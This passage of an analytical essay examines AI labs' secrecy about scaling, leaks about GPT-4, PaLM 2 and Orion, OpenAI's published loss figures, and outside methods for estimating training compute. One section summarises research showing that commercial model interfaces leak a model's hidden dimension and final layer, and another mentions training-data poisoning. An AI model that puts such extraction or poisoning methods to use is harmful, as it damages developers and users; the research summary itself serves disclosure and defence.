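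Individual disclosures are better evidence of a retreat than the averages. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute (6.0 × 10²³ FLOP) and dataset size (1.2 trillion tokens), but it disclosed neither for its 2025 model. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its compute provider. Meta released its Llama 4 models without a technical report, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes.

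One of the researchers' examples of decline is less clear. For Llama 2, Meta gave the number of chips, 16,000. For Llama 4, it gave the chip type and the total chip-hours, 7.38 million, but not the number of chips. The Index counts this as a loss, but the hours are more useful for estimating training compute, because a chip count does not show how long the chips ran.

The Index has two further limits as a measure of secrecy about scaling. None of its indicators covers scaling laws or loss curves, so a company could score 100 without publishing either. The first edition also appeared seven months after the GPT-4 report, too late to record the retreat from publication. Comparing what OpenAI and Google published about their models before 2023 and afterwards gives better evidence of that change.

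### Commercial secrecy and the race between labs

The commercial argument for secrecy is that research costs far more than copying its results. IBM gave the Index a rare breakdown for one of its Granite models, which cost $10 million in all: $4 million for data processing, $2 million for the search for good training settings, $2 million for the final pretraining run, and $2 million for later training and its experiments. A competitor that knew the right settings could have skipped the search. If every competitor could, companies would have less reason to pay for such searches. Anthropic cites competitive advantage and intellectual property as its reasons for withholding information on 27 of the Index's 100 indicators.

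In a 2017 article on openness in AI development, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that sharing an existing discovery lets more people benefit from it but may weaken the incentive to make the next one. He also noted that companies had their own reasons to publish, such as attracting researchers who want public credit for their work. As the commercial stakes grew, they evidently outweighed this recruiting advantage.

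IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose almost everything and stay in business, but it is weak evidence about the leading labs. The Granite model has only 8 billion parameters. IBM also sells to businesses that want to know how a supplier built its product, whereas OpenAI and Google had a technical lead to protect.

A better test of the argument is how long such a lead lasts. Nine months after GPT-4's release, Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% on MMLU, against 86.4% for GPT-4, although Google used a more elaborate prompting method. In September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the average lag between the best closed models and the best downloadable ones at about four months. Secrecy may still help the labs, since competitors might catch up even sooner if they published everything. But competitors can't gain much from details of a model they have already overtaken,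 so competition is a better reason to delay publication than to refuse it permanently. OpenAI was still withholding the size of GPT-4's dataset 14 months after release, when Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024) gave it a zero on that indicator and quoted the 2023 report as the reason.

Bostrom's other argument is that sharing methods shrinks the leading lab's advantage, which leaves it less room to slow down and take precautions without losing its lead. In an earlier mathematical model by Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, competing teams took greater risks the more they knew about one another's capabilities. This finding is probably the best safety argument for keeping scaling results from the public, because it applies to measures of progress as well as to methods. But the argument depends on the leader using its advantage to be careful, which outsiders can't check without information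 from the lab. It also gives no reason to withhold the results from a government body that would keep them secret.

### Misuse, theft and what a loss value reveals

In a 2020 paper, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, examined whether publishing AI research helps or hinders misuse. They argued that publication helps both attackers and defenders, and that the balance varies from case to case, depending on whether attackers would have found the result anyway, whether they have the means to use it, and whether defenders can do anything with it. In software security, publishing a flaw often leads to a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against assuming that AI works the same way, because some of the harms, such as convincing disinformation, exploit weaknesses in people and institutions that nobody can fix quickly.

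By their criteria, scaling results carry little risk from ordinary criminals, who can't afford the chips to act on them. A hostile government or a reckless company could afford the chips, but any organisation that can pay for a training run at 10²⁵ FLOP can also pay for small experiments and fit its own scaling law, so publication would mostly save it time. Defenders gain less from learning a scaling law than from learning about a software flaw, though a government could use a scaling law to start preparing earlier for stronger models.

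The risk of theft strengthens the case for secrecy. A company can guard the file containing a model's parameters by limiting how much data leaves its servers. Methods are harder to guard, because an employee can remember a good way of filtering text and take it to a new employer. They are also valuable, as Patel and Han's estimate of the gains from better data suggests. Not publishing methods is therefore a reasonable precaution for a company that also protects them internally.

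Google extended this argument to FLOP and parameter counts in its 2025 submission to the Index. It warned that these figures "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach" when combined with a description of the architecture and data, and that they could help bad actors reverse-engineer its models. On training data, it cited the risk of poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful text where a developer is likely to collect it.

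The arithmetic partly supports Google's position. Anyone who knows a model's training compute and parameter count can calculate its token count. For a model like Gemini Ultra, whose ratio of data to size Google had already hinted at, compute alone might be enough to calculate both parameters and tokens. Without such a hint, compute gives only the product of the two, which is enough for a regulator to apply a threshold, but a competitor would still have to guess the split. The risk of data poisoning also depends on how much detail a company discloses. A list of websites would help an attacker much more than percentages like Chinchilla's.

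A loss value reveals even less. With the constants printed in the Chinchilla paper, a loss of 1.94 could come from 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, or from 280 billion parameters and about 750 billion tokens. The second model takes about twice the compute to train. A developer with better data could reach the same loss with far fewer parameters or tokens. A competitor who learns only the loss knows that someone has reached it, but still has to work out how.

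A lab that is behind can still benefit from knowing that much, because it learns that a better method exists and is worth looking for. Publishing loss against absolute compute would also show competitors how efficient the method is. A public test set and a compute scale in FLOP make a loss figure useful to forecasters, but they would also let competitors measure themselves against it. OpenAI left out both when it released loss figures again in 2026.

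## Leaks about training runs, 2023 to 2026

Some of what Google and OpenAI withheld in 2023 came out within months. Reporters and analysts published figures for PaLM 2 and GPT-4 that outsiders still use, though neither company confirmed them. In November 2024, staff at three labs told reporters that larger models were disappointing, but gave few numbers. Outsiders can check part of that account against loss figures that OpenAI published two years later.

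### The figures for PaLM 2 and GPT-4

Days after Google announced PaLM 2 in May 2023, CNBC reported from internal documents that the model had 340 billion parameters and that Google had trained it on 3.6 trillion tokens. These figures imply about 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 2.9 times the compute of the original PaLM. They are consistent with Google's statement that the new model was smaller but took more compute. In a passage reproduced by Willison (2023), Google's report attributes the model's improvement to "meticulous data selection" and efficient design, but the leak showed that Google had also used 4.6 times as much text as it had for PaLM.

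Others introduced errors when they repeated the figures. *Google's new AI training data fivefold larger than predecessors*, published in Computing, presented them as casting doubt on a claim by Google that it had used a smaller dataset, but Google had claimed in its technical report only that the model was smaller. *PaLM 2 release* (2023), in the analyst newsletter The Memo, listed both numbers as "confirmed by CNBC", though only Google could have confirmed them. It also put PaLM 2 at about 34% of GPT-4's size, assuming that GPT-4 had 1 trillion parameters. Within two months, new leaks put GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion, which would make the ratio 19%.

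The first of these leaks came in June 2023, when the programmer George Hotz said on a podcast that GPT-4 consisted of eight components with 220 billion parameters each. In July SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, described 16 components of about 111 billion each. Both descriptions imply a total of about 1.8 trillion parameters. SemiAnalysis said GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the components, so the model used about 280 billion parameters per token. OpenAI had reportedly trained it on 13 trillion tokens, counting repeats, with around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days.

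Compute estimates should use the 280 billion figure rather than the headline 1.8 trillion, because N in the formula C ≈ 6ND should count only the parameters in use. With 280 billion the formula gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With 1.8 trillion it gives 1.4 × 10²⁶, more than six times as much. The reported number of chips and days also leads to roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but this agreement is weak evidence that the figures are right, since they all came from one article and whoever supplied them could have calculated one from the others.

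Epoch AI's public database lists GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an estimate based on these reports. In 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a keynote that OpenAI's most advanced model had about 1.8 trillion parameters, but he may have been repeating the leak. In 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* still cited the leaked chip count in discussing why nobody had yet trained a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute. Newer chips were about three times as good, so such a run would need some 800,000 of them for months, though this estimate would be wrong by the same proportion as any error in the leaked count.

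### What staff said in November 2024

The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg published the reports of disappointing models in quick succession. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects the main claims. Unnamed OpenAI staff said that a model code-named Orion had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training, but that the finished model improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Pretraining on synthetic data, meaning text written by other models, had made Orion too similar to its predecessors. Google staff described slower progress than expected on the next Gemini, despite more data and compute. Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus, and its sources said the model performed worse than the company had expected for its size and cost.

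Readers did not learn these models' loss or training compute, so they could not tell whether the models had performed worse than a scaling law predicted or only worse than people had hoped.

Staff could have seen a far smaller improvement from GPT-4 to Orion than from GPT-3 to GPT-4 even if the scaling law had held exactly. If the leaked figures are right, GPT-4 took about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3. If Orion took ten times as much as GPT-4, that step would lower the loss less than a third as much as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, assuming the corrected Chinchilla constants and compute-optimal training. Orion caught up with GPT-4 early in training and then gained little, but this isn't alarming either, because the gain per token shrinks over the course of any training run.

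### Rival explanations

Many people concluded that scaling had ended. Developers had used most of the good text on the web, and synthetic data had not made up the shortage. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found the laboratory Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that everyone was now looking for the next thing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to such claims, "There is no wall." Dario Amodei of Anthropic also saw no evidence that scaling was levelling off, but said it could at any time.

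Engineering trouble was another possibility. About a month after the reports, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor accepted in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that labs had trained larger models and not released them, but thought it premature to declare scaling dead. The loss in a large run may fail to settle, or a run spread over several data centres may suffer too many hardware faults. They also pointed out that nobody outside the labs knew which new data sources the labs had tried. Google, for example, could have trained on YouTube videos, which might or might not have helped.

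A third explanation was that the labs had found a better use for their chips. OpenAI had released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and for a while reinforcement learning produced similar gains at a small fraction of the cost of a bigger pretraining run. Transformer later added that the supply of chips was also a limit. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 of them. OpenAI also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments. Epoch estimated that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 in 2025 than for GPT-4.5.

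### The reports against OpenAI's later figures

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Its loss is among those that Pachocki published in November 2026.

| Model | Release | Log-perplexity | Change from row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | −0.006 |
| GPT-4.5 (Orion) | February 2025 | 0.876 | −0.028 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | −0.115 |

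The staff who described a disappointing period were broadly right. OpenAI lowered its loss by 0.034 in nearly two years, most of it with Orion, then went back to weaker base models. GPT-5.2 was still close to GPT-4, and Mowshowitz puts GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, at about the level of GPT-4.5. Raschka sees the same chart as support for his 2025 claim that pretraining was not plateauing. The chart does support him about what pretraining could still achieve, but OpenAI's 2025 base models look much more like a plateau.

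The early part of the comparison is uncertain because GPT-4o used a newer tokenizer than GPT-4, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for the switch. The newer tokenizer tends to split text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If it produced only 4% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, uncorrected figures would hide an improvement as large as the published fall from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The small change between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 does not have this problem if OpenAI kept the newer tokenizer.

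The loss figures count against the claim that scaling had ended. Orion had the lowest loss of any model OpenAI had released by then, and Astra's loss is lower than Orion's by four times the gap between GPT-4o and Orion. Some of this improvement could be an artefact, since OpenAI tested the models on code and recent models train on more code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the base models of 19 openly available reasoning models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection. The three measures correlated strongly, which weakens the objection, though OpenAI's models may differ from these.

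A weaker version of the claim is that Orion improved less than OpenAI's own scaling law had predicted. This remains untested because OpenAI has published neither Orion's training compute nor the loss it expected.

The evidence for a shift to reinforcement learning is better. Epoch AI found that after September 2024 the best score on its capability index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. It also notes that growth in METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, sped up by 40% in October 2024. So overall progress was accelerating in the month before the press reported a stall. Similarly, Ivanov found that open models' scores on Epoch's index rose by about 7 points a year even at a fixed pretraining loss, roughly half the rate of the open frontier.

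But the gains from reinforcement learning explain only why models got better while the loss stood still, not why it stood still. According to Transformer, OpenAI made a sensible choice with limited chips, whereas gw thinks it tried to scale up and failed. As evidence, gw cites a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that Spud, a base model from about March 2026, brought together the results of two years of research. The Information had also reported in late 2025 that OpenAI was developing new base models, code-named Shallotpeat and Garlic, to fix problems in its pretraining. Engineering trouble seems to me too well supported to dismiss, but OpenAI could also have been short of chips, and most of the testimony comes from people inside the company.

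Nobody could have predicted the recovery from the earlier loss figures. Cotra and Denain found that the fall in loss accelerated sevenfold in February 2026, from 0.022 to 0.156 a year. A forecaster who had known GPT-4.5's loss and the slower rate in early 2025 would have predicted a loss of about 0.84 for November 2026, when Astra reached 0.761. Publishing the loss values earlier would have settled the argument about the stall, but would not by itself have shown that it was about to end. News of what OpenAI was repairing would have been more useful, and The Information's reports on the new base models provided a little of it.

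### The exposure of Claude Mythos

In late March 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left a draft blog post about an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, in a data store that anyone could search. Anthropic blamed human error in configuring its publishing system. It confirmed that it was testing the model, which it called a "step change" in capability. The draft described a new tier of models, larger than the company's Opus models, previously its largest, and warned of their hacking abilities. In April, Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to a preview.

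Outsiders had firmer evidence from this leak than in 2024, because they had Anthropic's own text and the company promptly confirmed it. They learned that Anthropic had built a larger model and was pleased with it, whereas the last leak about a large Anthropic model had concerned the delayed Claude 3.5 Opus. They also learned about the hacking risk before the official announcement. But the text was a draft product announcement and did not give the model's parameter count, training tokens, compute or loss. Forecasters could not tell from it how much of the improvement came from pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning.

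### Selection, interest and correction

Leaks are a poor sample of what happens inside labs, because reporters have a reason to ask about a late product but not about a small experiment that went well. The November 2024 reports about three labs were also not independent observations. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that once one company admits to problems, others find it easier to do the same, and that o1 made it easier still because a company could now say it was moving to a better method. The three labs may have hit a common limit, or they may have had different problems that became public in the same week.

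Self-interest also affects what insiders say under their own names. Narayanan and colleagues observe that Sutskever had reason to promote scaling while OpenAI was raising money, and to play it down once he led a start-up with far less capital. Altman also had an interest, since he was still raising money when he denied that there was a wall, but his remark has held up better than Sutskever's. A speaker's interest is a reason to give a statement less weight, but it does not show that the statement is false.

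Narayanan and colleagues go further and argue that insiders know little that outsiders don't and are at most a few months ahead. They were wrong about the state of OpenAI's pretraining. The company had GPT-4's loss on this scale, or could have measured it, more than three years before the public saw it. They were closer to right about forecasting, since knowing about the stall did little to help predict what happened in 2026.

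A false figure can also survive for years, because correcting it would reveal the true one. If GPT-4 had half the parameters that SemiAnalysis reported, OpenAI could have corrected the error only by disclosing what it had withheld from its technical report. A company's silence is therefore not evidence that a leak is accurate.

The 2024 reports reached policy debates within weeks. Narayanan and colleagues wrote that the end of model scaling would make compute thresholds even harder to defend. In January 2025, Caputo cited growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall" as a reason to rethink laws that depended on pretraining. His advice to look at later training stages was sound whether or not pretraining had stalled. But a legislature that responded by no longer tracking pretraining would have stopped about a year before OpenAI's loss began its steepest recorded fall.

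## Estimating hidden training compute from outside

When a lab keeps a model's training compute secret, outsiders can estimate it from the model's design, test scores or price, or from the chips available to the lab. Epoch AI has done this for many models, and its database supplies many of the figures used in public debate. In December 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to check such estimates, and one analyst cut an earlier estimate to about a quarter of its original value in response.

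### Counting operations, chips and test scores

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the manual for its database, describes three methods for estimating training compute. Epoch prefers to count operations. For a language model, this means using C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, counting repeats. The leading labs no longer publish parameter or token counts, so this method works best on open models.

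The second method starts from the hardware:

compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that the manufacturer quotes. It depends on the number format, because many chips handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real run achieves, since chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another. Epoch puts it at 30–50% for large runs. For example, OpenAI said it had trained iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, for roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. Epoch assumed 16-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and 30% utilisation, which gives an estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

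If a developer hides its chip count, outsiders can roughly estimate it from the power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI tracks through permits and satellite images. An H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, draws 700 watts. Epoch multiplies this by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other overheads, which gives about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. A 100-megawatt site could therefore run about 73,000 H100s. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a limit on what the site could do in that time, and the developer may have used the site for something other than training.

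The third method uses benchmark scores. Epoch AI's analysts collect models whose compute they know and fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. They then combine many benchmarks to estimate how much compute a secretive lab's model would normally need to get its scores, and test the method by holding out some results. Epoch used this method to estimate that Claude 3 Opus took 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Forecasters can't use such estimates to study how well compute predicts scores, because the estimates are themselves based on scores. Epoch marks them so that users can filter them out.

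### The error range on GPT-4

The leaked chip count and training time for GPT-4 are enough for a hardware estimate. The chips were reportedly Nvidia's A100s, whose peak speed is 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 16-bit numbers.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Days | 90 | 95 | 100 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |

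Epoch's figure of 2.1 × 10²⁵ corresponds to a utilisation of about 33%. The high estimate is less than twice the low one, but this range understates the uncertainty because all three columns assume that the leak was accurate.

Epoch AI labels its compute estimates by confidence. "Confident" means a 90% chance that the true value lies within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. Epoch gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative entry because the estimate relies on second-hand reports. Its range therefore runs from 6.8 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The low end is barely above Chinchilla's compute, which is hard to believe of a model that did so much better on tests, so the label probably overstates the uncertainty here. Still, a regulator who took the range literally could not determine whether GPT-4 was above a threshold of 10²⁵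 FLOP, or even 10²⁶.

### Prices and model interfaces

A model's price gives a rough idea of its size, because bigger models cost more to run. An analyst can subtract an assumed profit margin from the price, convert the remaining cost into chip time, and work out how many parameters a chip could process in that time. The estimate is proportional to the assumed utilisation, so if the chips run at 40% of their peak and the analyst assumes 65%, the estimated model will be about 60% too large.

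Getting from size to training compute takes another assumption, the number of training tokens per parameter. If that ratio is r, the compute formula becomes

C ≈ 6rN²

Because the formula squares N, a 60% error in size becomes a 160% error in compute. Vladimir Nesov, who posts such estimates on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Nesov had put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models at about 650 billion parameters in use and assumed 120 tokens per parameter. From these figures, the formula gives 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

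In 2024 two research groups showed that commercial interfaces could reveal one part of a model's design, its hidden dimension, exactly or almost exactly. The hidden dimension is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048 for two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and recovered the last layer of each for under $20. They also found the hidden dimension of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, then widely used. OpenAI confirmed the number and asked them not to publish it. Matthew Finlayson, Xiang Ren and Swabha Swayamdipta, working separately, estimated it at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

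An outsider can infer little about training compute from a model's hidden dimension. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, two small open models from Meta, both have a hidden dimension of 4,096, but Meta trained the first on 2 trillion tokens and the second on 15 trillion. The second took about nine times as much compute. Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture of experts from the French company Mistral, has the same hidden dimension but 47 billion parameters, of which it uses 13 billion for each token. An outsider who knows only the hidden dimension still doesn't know the parameter count (N), the number of training tokens (D), or the data mixture.

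OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the technique harder to use. This protected some of their design but also limited outsiders' ability to hold providers to account. Finlayson's team had pointed out that customers could use the same outputs to detect unannounced changes to a model.

### Why Epoch thinks GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

Each earlier generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer noted that, on that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5. A month later, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argued that GPT-5 had very likely used less than its predecessor.

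Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made it worthwhile to expand post-training, and tripling its compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch estimated that a developer could use these methods to cut pretraining by roughly a factor of ten without losing performance. For example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training could match one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of ordinary post-training.

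That shows OpenAI could have beaten GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why it would have chosen to. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, or trained a smaller model for long enough to use as much compute. Epoch argues that scaling up reinforcement learning takes experiments and carefully made tasks, and that both take longer with a large model. OpenAI was also in a hurry, because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding.

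I find this plausible, and it fits OpenAI's return to weaker base models after GPT-4.5. But the loss figures don't show how much compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could increase that compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, reinforcement learning that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match pretraining after eight months. Epoch's conclusion therefore depends on how much OpenAI had scaled up reinforcement learning by the time it trained GPT-5.

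The conclusion also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. It is also unclear what counts as part of the final run. If a large model generates training text for a small one, an estimate for the small model could include some of the large model's compute or none of it.

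### How many models will pass 10²⁶ FLOP

Forecasters also use compute estimates to project how many models a legal threshold will cover. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. The first such model in Epoch's dataset was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025.

Epoch first projected the largest training run of each year from spending on chips, performance per dollar and the length of the run. In the middle scenario, the compute used in the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. Epoch then assumed that the compute of other models would be distributed below the largest run as it had been since 2010. It also assumed that the number of notable models would grow by 18% a year, and the number within a factor of ten of the largest run by 11%. It then drew models at random from this distribution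 and counted those above the threshold.

| Scenario | Main assumption | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Spending levels off once current projects are finished | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | Recent trends continue | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | Spending booms and more developers reach the frontier | about 80 | 528 |

The count treats a base model and the reasoning model built on it as one. It leaves out models that developers never announce and those whose compute Epoch could not estimate, which were 26 of the 70 notable models in 2023.

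Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started instead with the world's total AI compute. They assumed that it would grow about fourfold a year and that 30–40% of it would go to training models for release, then divided that share among models of different sizes. Their 90% interval for the end of 2028 is 45 to 148 models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with a median of 81. Epoch's middle scenario gives about 120 for the same date if its count grows steadily between 2027 and 2030. The agreement supports the arithmetic more than the inputs, because both teams relied on Epoch's database.

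Both projections are based on developers spending growing budgets on larger training runs, and neither includes algorithmic progress as an input. If developers find ways to build stronger models without larger runs, fewer models than projected will cross the threshold, even as models improve at the expected rate.

### Anthropic's statement of 4 December 2026

On the day that Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, Sam McCandlish, another of the company's co-founders, said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute it uses to train Claude. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that, according to McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some had taken considerably less. McCandlish added in a follow-up post, relayed by the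 pseudonymous forum user backslashN, that the figure included reinforcement learning.

Four days earlier David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had put leading frontier models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, had guessed the same for Claude Mythos based on Anthropic's total chip supply. In the table, the 2025 Claude figures come from Epoch AI's list of large models and the Grok 4 figure from Epoch AI's summary of its findings.

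| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Outside estimate |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Outside estimate |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Outside estimate, range 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Claude Opus 4 models | 3 × 10²⁶ | Nesov's earlier guess |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Outside estimate |
| Claude Mythos (2026) | about 10²⁷ | Greenblatt's guess |
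| "Leading frontier models" | about 10²⁷ | Sacks |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | below 10²⁶ | McCandlish |

Epoch's entries look fairly accurate in light of the statement, although they concern 2025 models, which it does not cover. Two of the three were already below 10²⁶ FLOP, and the range for Opus 4 includes that figure. An outsider who had assumed that Anthropic's 2026 models would use similar amounts of compute would not have been far wrong. But one who had applied the usual fivefold annual growth to Opus 4 would have expected its successor a year later to use about 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

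Sacks and Greenblatt could still be right, because the statement covers only "most" models. Nesov thinks Mythos and Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, and Sacks may have had other companies in mind. However, 10²⁷ FLOP is a poor description of a typical frontier model if some Claude models reached the frontier with less than a tenth of that. The difference matters to Sacks's argument that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would be a hundred times below the leading models.

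McCandlish gave no total for any single model and did not explain how Anthropic counts. A training run that uses 8-bit numbers can perform twice as many operations as a 16-bit run on the same chips in the same time. Epoch counts both kinds equally. Nesov suggests that Claude Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the output of a larger model. If so, its total would depend on whether Anthropic included any of the larger model's training. Outsiders also don't know whether Anthropic counted earlier training when it built a new release on an existing base model.

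Anthropic had reasons to publicise low figures. Since June it had recommended a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers, and the statement supported that proposal. The statement also presented Anthropic as more efficient than its competitors, though McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic could not see their data. But McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, and accepted that disclosing the figures would help competitors. I see no strong reason to disbelieve the statement, but outsiders can't check it.

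### Which methods miss a gain in efficiency

Counting operations still gives the right answer when a developer finds a more efficient training method, because 6ND is the number of operations regardless of how much they improved the model. Multiplying chips by time also still works, provided that the analyst knows which chips were used for the run and for how long.

Compute estimates based on benchmark scores fail when a secret model uses more efficient training methods. Suppose a new method makes each operation three times as useful, which is about what Nesov guesses for the methods that became available in 2026. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP will score like an older one trained with 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and an analyst using the older models' curve will report the larger number. Epoch AI tries to compare models of similar efficiency, but an analyst can't choose the right comparison without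 knowing how efficient the secret model is.

Estimates from a company's total chip supply are even worse for this purpose. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, it could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about four days. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If an hour on an H100 costs $2, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending.

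Labs use most of their compute for work other than the training runs that outsiders try to estimate. Epoch AI found from press reports that OpenAI had used most of its 2024 compute for experiments. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore estimates each lab's total use for research and for serving models, which the same evidence supports better than it supports estimates of individual training runs. This total sets an upper limit on the size of a training run, but the limit is now so high that it does little to narrow the estimate.

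Price-based estimates can go wrong in several places at once. After the disclosure, Nesov revised the guess for the Opus 4 models as follows.

| Assumption | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation when serving the model | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Parameters in use | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Training compute, from 6rN² | 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

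The smaller model and the lower token ratio each cut the estimate by about half. Nesov chose these values to fit the new information, and other combinations would fit as well. A gain in efficiency may not show up in the price customers pay, because the company can keep the old price and make a larger profit.

Mythos shows how hard it is to separate the effects of scale from those of efficiency. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a passage about an advance whose details were too "research-sensitive" to publish, then names a larger training run as another likely factor. Greenblatt's guess of 10²⁷ FLOP also matches the long-run trend, but estimates from chip supply and past growth can agree and both be wrong if the developer has found a method that needs less compute.

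These errors also affect plans for international control of AI. backslashN worries about Plan A, a proposal under which labs would publish their algorithmic advances on the assumption that monitors were watching every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needed only 10²⁶ FLOP, about 32,000 H100s could train it in 90 days at 40% utilisation, so monitors would have to watch much smaller clusters than if it needed 10²⁷. Nesov replies that the most dangerous abilities may need larger runs. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a competitor with three times the efficiency would still need 10²⁶ to match it. The statement about "most" Claude models can't settle this disagreement because it doesn't give the compute used for Fable or Mythos.

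## Forecasting from public recipes, published charts and benchmarks

An estimate of training compute is of limited use to a forecaster who doesn't know how much training methods have improved. Labs measure that improvement on their own models and keep most of the results private, so outsiders have looked for substitutes. Some retrain old public models or estimate slopes from the few charts that labs release. Others ignore training and extrapolate benchmark scores.

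### Retraining the recipes of 2019 to 2025

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress came from statistics on published models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared 230 models and estimated that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. But the models with the most compute also tended to use it most efficiently, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis by Whitfill suggesting that correcting for this could lower the estimate about tenfold.

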